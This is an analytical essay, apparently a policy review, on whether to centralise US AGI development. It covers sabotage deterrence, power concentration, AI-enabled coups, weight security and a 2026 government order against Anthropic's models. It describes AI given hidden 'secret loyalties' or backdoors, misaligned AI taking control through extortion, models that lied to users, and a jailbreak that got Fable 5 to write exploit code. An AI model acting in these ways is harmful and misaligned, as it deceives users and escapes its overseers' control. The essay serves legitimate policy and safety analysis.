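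Nobody knows how quickly fusion would have advanced with more varied funding, so the case isn't conclusive, but it points to a danger for AI. Supporters of the large tokamak based their case on scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with size, and a national AI project built around one enormous training run would make a similar bet. Concentrating resources on current methods could save time if they are good enough to reach AGI, but if AGI needs a new idea, several independent companies are more likely to find it than a single project.

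Another commenter gave a more ordinary reason to expect a slowdown: a single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competitors. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could achieve less than a well-run one. Nobody could easily tell that the project was badly run, because there would be no other American project to compare it with. One of the note's authors tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development than to speed it up, but added that a large enough increase in compute could change that.

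Other participants expected a merger to speed up progress. A monopoly could charge more for its products and pay researchers less, which would leave more money for development. But private spending in 2026 suggests that money isn't the main constraint on the leading companies, so the government's ability to give the project priority for chips and power might help more.

The case for a speed-up is strongest for the size of training runs, which Berg and Ho estimated, and weakest for the pace of new ideas. The balance could change. If AI systems eventually do most of the research, a project will need fewer human managers and more compute, so pooling may help most just before or during an intelligence explosion.

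A slower project wouldn't necessarily be worse. The commenter who raised the fusion case seems to have seen slower progress as an advantage because it would leave more time to make AI safe. Davidson and Hadshar called this reasonable but said they didn't favour bureaucracy that slows everything down and makes people less competent, including at safety work. But in the earlier example, an American project that lost more than eight months overall would fall behind China. The extra time would then last only until China reached human-level AI, and the United States would have no lead that would let it pause.

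### Threats to disable the project

So far, China has responded by building its own AI faster. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival would also have good reason to sabotage an American project. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, waiting would mean accepting either permanent American dominance or, if the Americans lost control of their AI, a catastrophe for everyone.

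The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a country doesn't try to build superintelligence because its rivals would disable the attempt. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that corrupt a training run, then move to open attacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The authors think something like this standoff already exists, and that it applies to China's projects as well as American ones.

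They think a Manhattan Project for AI would be especially provocative because it would show that the country was trying to win outright, and its huge data centres would be impossible to hide. They recommend using the threat of sabotage to deter such a project, while keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and competing with China in ordinary ways. To make the standoff more stable, governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of their AI projects.

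Supporters of a national project can answer that a government would be better than a company at defending itself. Aschenbrenner expects adversaries to try sabotage or even open attacks, and sees this as a reason to put the project under government protection. The project could also divide its chips among many sites. Berg and Ho calculated the power needs of a single site because that was the hardest case for the electricity supply, so their estimate doesn't mean the project would have to offer China a single target.

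A more basic objection is that the threat may not be believable. Bombing a data centre in the United States would risk a nuclear war, so American leaders might doubt that China would dare. Covert cyberattacks are less risky, but they may only delay the project. In the earlier example, a six-month delay would cut the 14-month lead back to eight months, which would cancel the benefit of pooling but wouldn't prevent superintelligence.

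China would also have to know when to act. Satellites can show it a large data centre, but not whether the AI inside has begun to improve itself rapidly. If China waits for clear evidence, it may act too late. If it acts on weak evidence, it may attack a harmless project and start an unnecessary conflict. Inspections could reduce this danger, but rivals would have to agree to them.

These problems make MAIM an unreliable way to keep the peace, but a single American project could still be attacked. China might try sabotage without being certain it would succeed, and even a small chance of war between nuclear powers would be a serious risk. The same danger would arise if a private company came close to superintelligence, since its government could take over the results. A merger adds to the danger mainly by making American intentions look more hostile and by concentrating the work that an attacker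 would want to stop.

### Why winning might not be worth a race

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a broader objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start by assuming that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. These assumptions could motivate the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose everything might start a war, and the racers would have little time to make sure they could control their AI. Even a victory could undermine democracy by giving the winning government too much power.

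They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers that nobody races and would race only if it expected the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows how the United States might value the four outcomes, with higher numbers being better. China's values are the same with the roles reversed.

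| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 1 |
| US races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. The United States expects a payoff of 4p + (1 − p) if it also holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p) if it races, so holding back is at least as good as racing when p is at least 1/2. If the two countries could check on each other well enough to raise p above 1/2, neither would want to race. An American Manhattan Project would lower p by convincing China that the United States wasn't going to hold back. China would then race as well, creating the threat that was supposed to justify the project.

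The strongest reply is that governments may not value the outcomes this way. If American leaders were confident that they could control superintelligence, they might give racing alone a 5 instead of a 3. Racing would then be better for them whatever China did, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Kuiken's preference for AGI in American hands is closer to this view, although he also acknowledged the risks. Leaders' willingness to cooperate therefore depends largely on how likely they think they are to lose control of their own AI. Better evidence of that danger could make them more willing to cooperate even if their attitude to China stayed the same.

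Another reply is that the United States would need good reason to trust China to keep an agreement. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but a government could still hide a better algorithm or a small secret project. If American officials thought there was only a one-in-three chance that China would keep an agreement, racing would be the better choice according to the table. In that case, Katzke and Futerman's argument supports developing better verification methods, but it doesn't show that the United States should hold back before they exist.

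Aschenbrenner suggests combining a race with an agreement. A coalition of democracies would build superintelligence first, then share its peaceful benefits with other countries and promise not to attack them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they used AI. He compares this with the bargain under which countries without nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. But accepting the offer would leave China relying on an American promise it could no longer enforce. If superintelligence is as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, China would have good reason to reject the offer and try to stop the project before it succeeded.

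## What a single Western project would do to power, access and security

A single American project could beat China to AGI without an accident or a war and still endanger democracy at home. Mainly because of this danger, Davidson and Hadshar, in their note for Forethought, tentatively judge that merging the American developers would do more harm than good, though they think the overall effect is very unclear. They expect a merger to concentrate power to an extreme degree and bring few benefits. They doubt it would do much to prevent an AI takeover, since China might race harder in response and the government could probably regulate the worst effects of competition between American companies without a merger.

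In Forethought's note, centralising means leaving only one project that does pre-training. One commenter objected that regulation strict enough to stop dangerous racing would also be a form of centralisation, because a central body would decide who could train which models. A Forethought author replied that a regulator who can block a training run doesn't have sole control of the technology. Most of the note's case against a merger is about what an organisation with sole control could do.

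### How a merger would concentrate power

Suppose one of five American developers secretly trains its AI to favour the company's own interests. Researchers at the other four know enough to recognise the problem and have a commercial reason to expose it. If the five merged, most of these researchers would work for the project they would otherwise scrutinise. This is one reason Forethought expects a single project to be less constrained than any of the separate companies, as well as richer. It would also be under less pressure to show that its AI served the public, because customers who distrusted it couldn't switch to an American competitor.

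A merger would probably also bring AI development closer to the government. Officials will work with the leading developers however many there are, but the president and senior officials have limited time, so they could involve themselves much more deeply in one project than in five. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the government would come to depend on the project. Close supervision might prevent some abuses by the project's staff, but it would make abuses by the government easier, since the same few people could influence both institutions.

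How much a merger would concentrate power depends on what would happen without one. If one company was going to pull far ahead, or a few companies were going to collude, a small group would gain great power anyway. Forethought even describes a case in which a merger would spread power more widely. This would happen if separate companies would have given the United States enough of a lead to dominate the world, but the merger slowed American progress enough for China to remain powerful. Forethought gives this case little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

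### Who would get to use advanced AI

Competing companies try to offer better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would have less reason to do any of this, so Forethought expects the rest of the world to have worse access to AI.

A simple example shows how much a monopoly could raise prices. Suppose 100 potential customers value an AI service at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month, and each customer costs $10 a month to serve. Strong competition would push the price towards $10, and about 90 people would buy the service. A monopolist that charged a price P would make a profit of (P − 10)(100 − P), which is highest when P is $55. At that price, only 45 people would buy. A government project wouldn't have to maximise its profits and might subsidise access instead, but it would face no market pressure to do so.

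A single project would have a reason to sell access to its AI rather than hoard it, because selling access to powerful AI would be extremely profitable. But it could sell an older model at a high price and keep its best model for itself. A company with four close competitors couldn't do this for long, because one of them could win its customers by releasing a better model.

One commenter thought unequal access hardly mattered, since capabilities spread eventually and people could wait a few years for them, and was much more worried about totalitarianism. The reply was that unequal access makes totalitarianism more likely. If only the project's leaders and their allies had AI that could plan, persuade and do research far better than people can, journalists, courts and opposition parties would struggle to resist them. Their advantage could become permanent within those few years.

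Wide access has its own dangers. Another commenter pointed out that nobody wants many independent owners of other weapons of mass destruction. If some AI capabilities turn out to be similarly dangerous, regulators would have to restrict them while leaving safer ones available. They could do this with several developers, but the restrictions would be harder to enforce than with one.

### How a small group could seize power

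Coups have usually needed many people's cooperation, so soldiers or officials could stop one by refusing. Davidson and Hadshar, with Lukas Finnveden, argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, the plotters no longer need those people to cooperate.

A plot to gain power could start inside an AI developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begins using it to gather power. This scenario takes place in a private company, so keeping several developers wouldn't remove the risk. But other companies would probably have AI of similar strength, which could help the authorities notice and resist the plot. With a single project, nobody else in the West would have comparable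 AI.

Another route is through the armed forces. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), foreign enemies, people at the companies that build AI-controlled armies, or politicians already in office could take over the AI that runs those armies through hacking, political subversion or instructions that an insider had hidden in the system. When leaders already in office seize powers they have no right to, political scientists call it a self-coup. A close union of the project and the government would make this version the easiest.

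Forethought is particularly concerned about "secret loyalties", hidden biases in an AI towards its developers or some other small group. Such an AI might give government ministers advice that subtly favoured the group, or it might contain a backdoor that the group could use to take control once officials and generals relied on the AI. A secret loyalty would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could examine its models. Competition could also make concealment easier, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

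A seizure of power can be gradual. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that modern democracies more often decline because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups. Such a leader would find it easier to take control of one AI project than several. The paper also discusses counterbalancing, which means dividing a state's forces so that no one commander can seize power. Dividing control of AI could have a similar effect, but only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering from an attempted takeover.

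Having several AI companies may protect less against a coup if they share infrastructure or answer to the same government. Suppose a lawful government could defeat a coup with the help of any one of three AI companies. If the companies are fully independent, the plotters must disable all three. If two of them run their models in data centres owned by the same cloud provider, the plotters need to control only that provider and the third company. If the president can give orders to all three, a president attempting a self-coup might not have to disable any of them. Several companies under tight government control might therefore offer little more protection than one.

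A human coup could also help misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) take over, so people who worry mainly about misalignment have reason to worry about coups too. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control.

### Power that nobody abuses

Some critics compare a single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its holder enormous power over others and corrupts people who try to use it for good. They object to such a project even if its leaders have the best intentions. If one organisation could overpower everyone else, everyone else would live at its mercy, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. A company that grows by selling things people want doesn't wrong anyone in this way, but a project that gathers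 enough power to take over the world might, even if most people were pleased with the results.

One explanation of how power corrupts is that people mostly treat each other decently partly because they depend on others who have roughly equal power. Someone with absolute power no longer faces this pressure and may gradually behave worse. The project would also attract people who want power for its own sake. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligent AI that we could safely trust with control of the world, or how to reliably choose a person for that role.

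Governments already have armies that could overpower their citizens, and many of them remain democratic. But governments depend on soldiers to follow orders and workers to pay taxes. The comparison with the Ring is much more convincing if AI ends that dependence than if it only makes governments more efficient.

On this view, an international coalition would be better than a single company or country because its members could restrain each other. It could still lack legitimacy if citizens of the member countries hadn't agreed to it, and there might be no time to ask them during an intelligence explosion. Two or three separate projects would also help, provided they didn't collude. The critics admit that they leave out opposing arguments and that a single project might still be the best available option, but their case is a reason to demand more of anyone who proposes one.

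### Protecting the models from theft

A merger looks more attractive as a way to stop spies and criminals from stealing model weights. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each of them, and probably the government's best protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND Corporation research which found that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights.

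However, a national project would be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also have more to defend if it was much larger than all the companies it replaced combined. A commenter objected that one project with the same total resources as several companies would probably have less to defend. One of the note's authors replied with an example in which the government, wanting to beat China, merges three companies of 100 employees each into a project of 1,000. The merged project would have fewer security systems but more than three times as many people a foreign agency could recruit. Limiting access to a small number of people, as Aschenbrenner suggests, would reduce the problem.

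The commenters mainly disagreed with the note about whether a government could secure several projects at once. One argued that overall security would be only as good as the weakest project's. Another gave an example in which a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project, but a 33% chance of robbing each of three smaller ones because less effort goes into each attack. The chance that at least one attack on the three projects succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The table extends the calculation to other levels of security.

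| Projects | Chance of theft from each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Three | 50% | 88% |
| Three | 33% | 70% |
| Three | 21% | 51% |
| Three | 10% | 27% |

Three projects can therefore be as secure overall as the single project only if each one is much more secure than the single project. The calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently and that all three models are equally worth stealing. If the projects used similar defences, an attack that failed against one would probably fail against the others too, and the total risk would be lower.

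One of the note's authors answered that each project's security only needs to be good enough, even if a single project's would be better. The author expected the US government to be able to provide "SL4" security, and perhaps "SL5", to two to five projects. These are the top two levels on RAND's five-point scale. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states, and SL5 most of their top-priority ones. The government could also set strict standards and leave companies to meet them. Companies would have a strong financial reason to do so if they couldn't train new models otherwise. But Forethought admits that inspectors might struggle to check whether a company had complied.

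Nobody in this exchange had evidence about how many projects the government could protect. The number probably depends on whether the main constraint is money, which the companies have, or people experienced in defending against foreign intelligence agencies, who are scarce. A merger would help more if the main constraint is people.

Forethought thinks a merger would be better at stopping criminals and weaker states than at stopping China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive to steal once the Americans had put everything into one project. One commenter doubted this, because better security makes theft harder for China too. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that it would, all else being equal, but thought China's stronger motive might offset the added difficulty.

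Strong security can make it harder to limit the project's power. Isolating staff and keeping models secret protects the weights, but it also prevents outside experts from checking the models for secret loyalties. With several projects, some of these experts would at least have their own frontier models for comparison.

### Limits on a single project

Forethought hasn't seen a plan that comes close to making a single project safe from abuses of power, mainly because any limits would depend on policy. If a company keeps its best model from customers, it loses them to its competitors. A monopoly would lose much less by doing this, and only its overseers could make it change course, though by then they might be much weaker than the project.

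The most radical way to limit a single project is to have it do only pre-training and safety testing, and supply its models to competing private companies. One detailed version calls for more than five such companies. The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or design products for its own benefit. The companies would also have the expertise to study its models and a commercial reason to complain if it shared them late.

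Companies would have little leverage over the project because they couldn't get a comparable model anywhere else. The project would also need to adapt some of its models to do its own AI research. During an intelligence explosion, these could be the most valuable AI systems in existence, and the project would have them first. An outside regulator would need to know what the project used internally, compare it with what the companies received, and be able to stop the next training run if the gap grew too large. Sharing near-best models with Congress, the courts and independent auditors as well would help them keep up.

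Forethought also suggests restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that a developer with a temporary lead could use its influence to shape regulations that make the lead permanent. Auditors could follow the project's money and courts could punish violations. But these limits suit a private monopoly better than a government project, whose leaders would brief the president directly instead of hiring lobbyists, perhaps with advice written by their own AI.

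Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a US government project. Congress would give a board of civilian technical experts legal authority to approve or block the training of larger models and their use within the project. A model would have to pass checkpoints before and after pre-training, before internal use, and before the project gave it access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. The model could proceed only if a supermajority of the board voted to approve it.

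Anyone on a technical team who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run without waiting for the board, and extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take it to an independent panel through a representative, so their managers wouldn't learn who they were. A special inspector general could audit the project's safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the team that estimates risks from the people who decide how much risk to accept.

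These safeguards are mainly meant to prevent accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the scope of her proposal. To keep the board from becoming too powerful, she would limit it as far as possible to technical safety and leave decisions about the AI's strategic use to the rest of the government. The board could therefore block an unsafe model but would have little say over a safe one that the president wanted to use against political opponents.

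She proposes that the president choose the board's members and the Senate confirm them, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a similar body that oversees nuclear weapons facilities. This safeguard has weakened since she wrote. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent agencies from such dismissals. A president could now probably dismiss board members who refused to approve a training run. If the law banned training without the board's approval, the president would still need the Senate to confirm more compliant replacements. Congress would therefore keep some influence as long as the project obeyed the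 law.

If the project's staff broke the law, the government would have to stop them physically. This could be difficult because Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote off switch. Even the president would have to order a halt through a designated person inside the project. Her proposal includes a plan for responding to a coup by insiders, which could involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That might work against a few rogue researchers, but it would be much less useful if the president were one of the plotters or the armed forces already relied on the project's AI.

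### If misaligned AI is the greater danger

Davidson and Hadshar would be more favourable to a merger if the government could secure only one project, if regulation failed to restrain competition between American companies, or if China lacked the compute to respond. They would also be more favourable if someone designed a single project that couldn't abuse its power, or if a good version became politically achievable. They would have to reconsider if centralisation turned out to be unavoidable. They warn that a good single project and good regulation of several projects both depend on a competent government, so a government that can't manage one probably can't manage the other.

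They could also be wrong about the relative size of the risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher may worry more about misalignment than about a dictatorship, because nobody can use AI to become a dictator if the AI takes power for itself.

Let m be the chance that misaligned AI takes over, and c the chance that a small group of people seizes power if it doesn't. The total risk is m + (1 − m)c. For illustration, the table assumes that c is 5% with several projects and 15% with one.

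| AI takeover risk with several projects | AI takeover risk with one | Total risk with several | Total risk with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| 60% | 45% | 62% | 53% |
| 60% | 60% | 62% | 66% |

In the first two rows, merging reduces the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter, so it is worthwhile only if that risk starts above 32%. In the last row, the risk from misaligned AI is very high, but merging has no effect on it and makes things worse overall. Anyone who favours a merger on these grounds therefore needs to believe both that AI is dangerous and that a merged project would be safer. The formula also treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which is debatable, since some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

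The commenter who made the most detailed case for a merger thought that each project is another chance to build a misaligned AI, and that one such failure could be enough because attack is easier than defence. Humans die easily, care about their families and give in to threats, so an AI could gain control through extortion without killing many people. If one company built a safe AI and another built a misaligned one three months later, the safe AI might not be able to protect anyone. The commenter wanted one carefully controlled project that would use its first safe AI systems for safety research and build nothing more powerful until it was confident that the next system would be safe.

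A Forethought author replied that a single responsible company could also save the rest. It could find and share a way to align powerful AI, publish convincing evidence that ordinary training methods produce dangerous AI, or show that a careful developer can still make money. The author thought five projects, two of which had solved alignment, would be safer than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The author thought this view better described the next few years, but that the situation could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

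The commenter gave these achievements a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe if they happened. The last two figures are low because the commenter doubted that competitors would follow a good example. Companies had shared little safety research that was useful in products, because sharing it would give away valuable secrets.

People with strong fears about misaligned AI don't always support a merger. Another commenter, who works on AI alignment, opposed a US government project in the near future because they thought Trump would probably put someone in charge who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. The commenter saw cooperation with the European Union and other allies as one way to get more responsible leadership, but doubted that Trump would give up enough influence or that the United States would accept much weaker partners as equals.

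By the time the two main participants returned to their argument in 2025, companies had released models that lied blatantly to users, and people had kept using these models because they were so capable. The commenter had become somewhat less hopeful that customers would reward safer AI. The author, apparently Davidson, agreed and had grown more worried about racing, but didn't expect a typical government project to do much better. He still thought two projects would probably be better than one, and he thought two would probably be better than six as well.

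## Whether centralisation can be avoided: the United States in 2026

Keeping several AGI projects is an option only if more than one can survive. Forethought's 2024 note discusses three arguments that only one will. Training may become so expensive that the market has room for only one developer, the first company to automate AI research may leave the others far behind, or the US government may take control because AGI matters so much to national security. Forethought considers centralisation plausible but thinks none of these arguments makes it inevitable. Events in 2026 offer some evidence on each argument, especially the one about government.

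### How many developers the market can support

A training run costs the same whether the finished model has a thousand customers or a billion. A company that serves the whole market can spread that cost over all customers. If five companies split the market, each must pay for its own training run and spread the cost over fewer customers. As training gets more expensive, some companies may drop out.

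Forethought replies that the number of projects that can survive depends on revenue relative to development costs. Suppose AGI earns $300 billion after running costs, and each project costs $100 billion to develop. Three projects with equal shares would each earn $100 billion and break even. With a fourth, each would earn $75 billion and lose $25 billion. If development costs rose and revenue rose in proportion, there would still be room for three projects.

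But competitors usually cut prices, which shrinks the total they have to share. In the Cournot model, a standard economic model of competition, companies first decide how much to supply, and the price then settles at whatever level sells it all. This suits AI fairly well, because companies need data centres before they can serve more customers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, each of N equal companies earns

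4M/(N + 1)²

where M is what a monopolist would earn. Each company sells 1/(N + 1) of the amount customers would buy at running cost. Its profit on each sale is the same fraction of the gap between the running cost and the most any customer would pay. For a monopolist both fractions are one half, which gives M. The table takes M to be $300 billion.

| Projects | Earnings of each if the total stays at $300 billion | Earnings of each with price competition |
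|---|---|---|
| One | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Two | $150 billion | $133 billion |
| Three | $100 billion | $75 billion |
| Four | $75 billion | $48 billion |

With price competition, the market can support two projects instead of three. Competition is unlikely to be fierce enough to leave only one, because models differ in their strengths and no company has the capacity to serve everyone at once. If customers thought the models were interchangeable and always bought the cheapest, two sellers would undercut each other until the price only just covered running costs. Neither would recover its $100 billion, so only one could last.

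Forethought also points out that a single project might never come about even if it were the cheapest arrangement, since two companies that both cover their costs can go on duplicating each other's work. Competition might even produce enough innovation to outweigh the cost of the duplication. Antitrust law is another obstacle to a monopoly, but a weak one if the government wants a merger, because officials could decline to enforce the law and Congress could grant an exemption.

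Investors in 2026 have been willing to fund more than one developer. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue approached $47 billion in May, 47 times its level in early 2025, and that the company was heading for its first profitable quarter. In November it sold about $81 billion of shares (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), which would cover most of the cost of a project in the example. The Decoder values OpenAI at $852 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can also fund its capital spending from the profits of its enormous advertising business.

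These sums mostly reflect what investors expect AI to earn later. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that project a loss of $14 billion in 2026 and $44 billion in total from 2023 to 2029. A developer with a rich enough owner can survive for years without covering its costs. Elon Musk's xAI is in a weaker position than OpenAI, having lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, but it has stayed in business and is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

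The frontier is still fairly concentrated. Gul describes a contest among three American companies, leaving out xAI and Meta even though both spend heavily on AI. Money is therefore not enough to reach the frontier, and the number of companies there could fall further. A collapse in investors' confidence might cause this faster than rising costs would, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money much more than Google does. But these figures are not evidence that the market has room for only one company.

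### How far ahead one developer could get

A company could also end up alone because its AI improved too quickly for anyone to catch up. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor when AI takes over its research and speeds up the work tenfold. In the three months before the competitor reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have in 30 months at the old pace. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the leader makes only six months' worth of progress. A short lead can therefore become a very large one if the speed-up is large, but the leader has only three months to turn its advantage into power over everyone else.

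No leading American company seems far enough ahead to dominate the others. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model, released in June 2026, can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. That advantage is potentially dangerous, but it is limited to one field, and the claim rests on the company's assessment of its own product. The US government also made Anthropic withdraw the model within hours, so the company's lead did not enable it to resist the state.

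AI may soon do its own research. In early June Anthropic warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, and joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards, as Lichtenberg reports. If all three leading companies automate their research at about the same time, AI could progress very fast without any of them gaining a decisive lead. The danger is greatest if one company automates its research well before the others and keeps the result to itself.

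Forethought is very concerned about this possibility but thinks governments could make it very unlikely with the right rules. One such rule would give outsiders substantial oversight of how the leading project trains and uses its AI, so they would notice if it sought influence illegitimately. Anthropic now promises to give officials access to its most capable models before a broad release, which is a step in this direction. But a company could gain a decisive lead by using a model only internally, so overseers would need to see internal research too.

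Another rule would make the leader sell cheap API access to models close to its best. Everyone else could then use similar AI, and the leader couldn't hoard its capabilities or charge monopoly prices. For security reasons, however, governments may be most reluctant to let a company share the capabilities that would most help it dominate others. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, and gives the public a version with more safeguards.

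Forethought's most unusual suggestion is to make the leader sell older model weights to competing AGI projects. It would have to offer the weights of models trained with a tenth as much "effective compute" as its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so a company that doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms has four times as much. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a competitor that buys the weights is at most

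ln 10/ln g

years behind. With tenfold annual growth this is one year, and with hundredfold growth it is six months. The rule therefore adjusts itself to an intelligence explosion: the faster the leader moves, the sooner it has to share.

This would limit the gap in effective compute to a factor of ten, but more organisations would hold the weights of powerful models, which would make theft easier. Competitors would need enough chips to run the models, and a tenfold gap might still matter a great deal if it separated human-level AI from something much better. Forethought accepts that the leader would remain hugely powerful even if all these measures worked. The measures also have to be in place before the lead becomes large, since a company with a decisive advantage might refuse to comply.

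### The order of 12 June

The government could control which models companies release, take part ownership of each company, or merge the companies into one project. Only a merger would directly reduce the number of projects. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked access to an American company's leading models for the first time.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both were built on the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners in cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around some of Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws in response, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

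On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

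Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, at least eight other models could reproduce the code that exploited the flaw, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But if the tests were right, the order stopped foreigners from getting help with these flaws from an American model when they could get the same help from a Chinese one.

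The administration's motives were also in doubt because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, and that the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" in March. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

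On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

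Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in exchange for promises from Anthropic. The company agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised to set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and give officials a large amount of computing power for testing.

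### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It can privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Commerce had never used one this broadly against an AI model.

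The published letter to Anthropic relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence uses by people and organisations from certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second an odd choice, because the order applied to foreigners from every country and Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

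A more basic problem is that using an AI model may not count as receiving an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over model weights would probably count, but an ordinary customer only sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

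The government's best reply is probably that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese laboratories doing. But the essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled version. Engineers can sometimes do that with great effort, and the rules still don't treat sharing the compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

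Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if someone needed them to build a controlled item. But the order covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so judges may never rule on whether the order was legal. Its doubtful legal basis hardly mattered in practice. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, and few companies would risk defying the government over national security while waiting for a ruling.

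### Control over release without a merger

The order supports the prediction that the US government will want a say in frontier AI. It also supports Forethought's reply that this doesn't require a single project. The Commerce Department stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users without owning any part of Anthropic, and the same companies were still competing when the dispute ended.

Competition helped expose the problem. Amazon sells Anthropic's models but also develops its own, so its researchers had the expertise to test Fable 5 and some reason to look for weaknesses. A single project would lose most of this scrutiny. Separate companies have also coordinated on a narrow safety problem. After the order, with the government's encouragement, Amazon, Google and Microsoft began working with Anthropic on a common way to judge the severity of a jailbreak (a technique for getting around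 a model's safeguards). The rating would depend on how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find.
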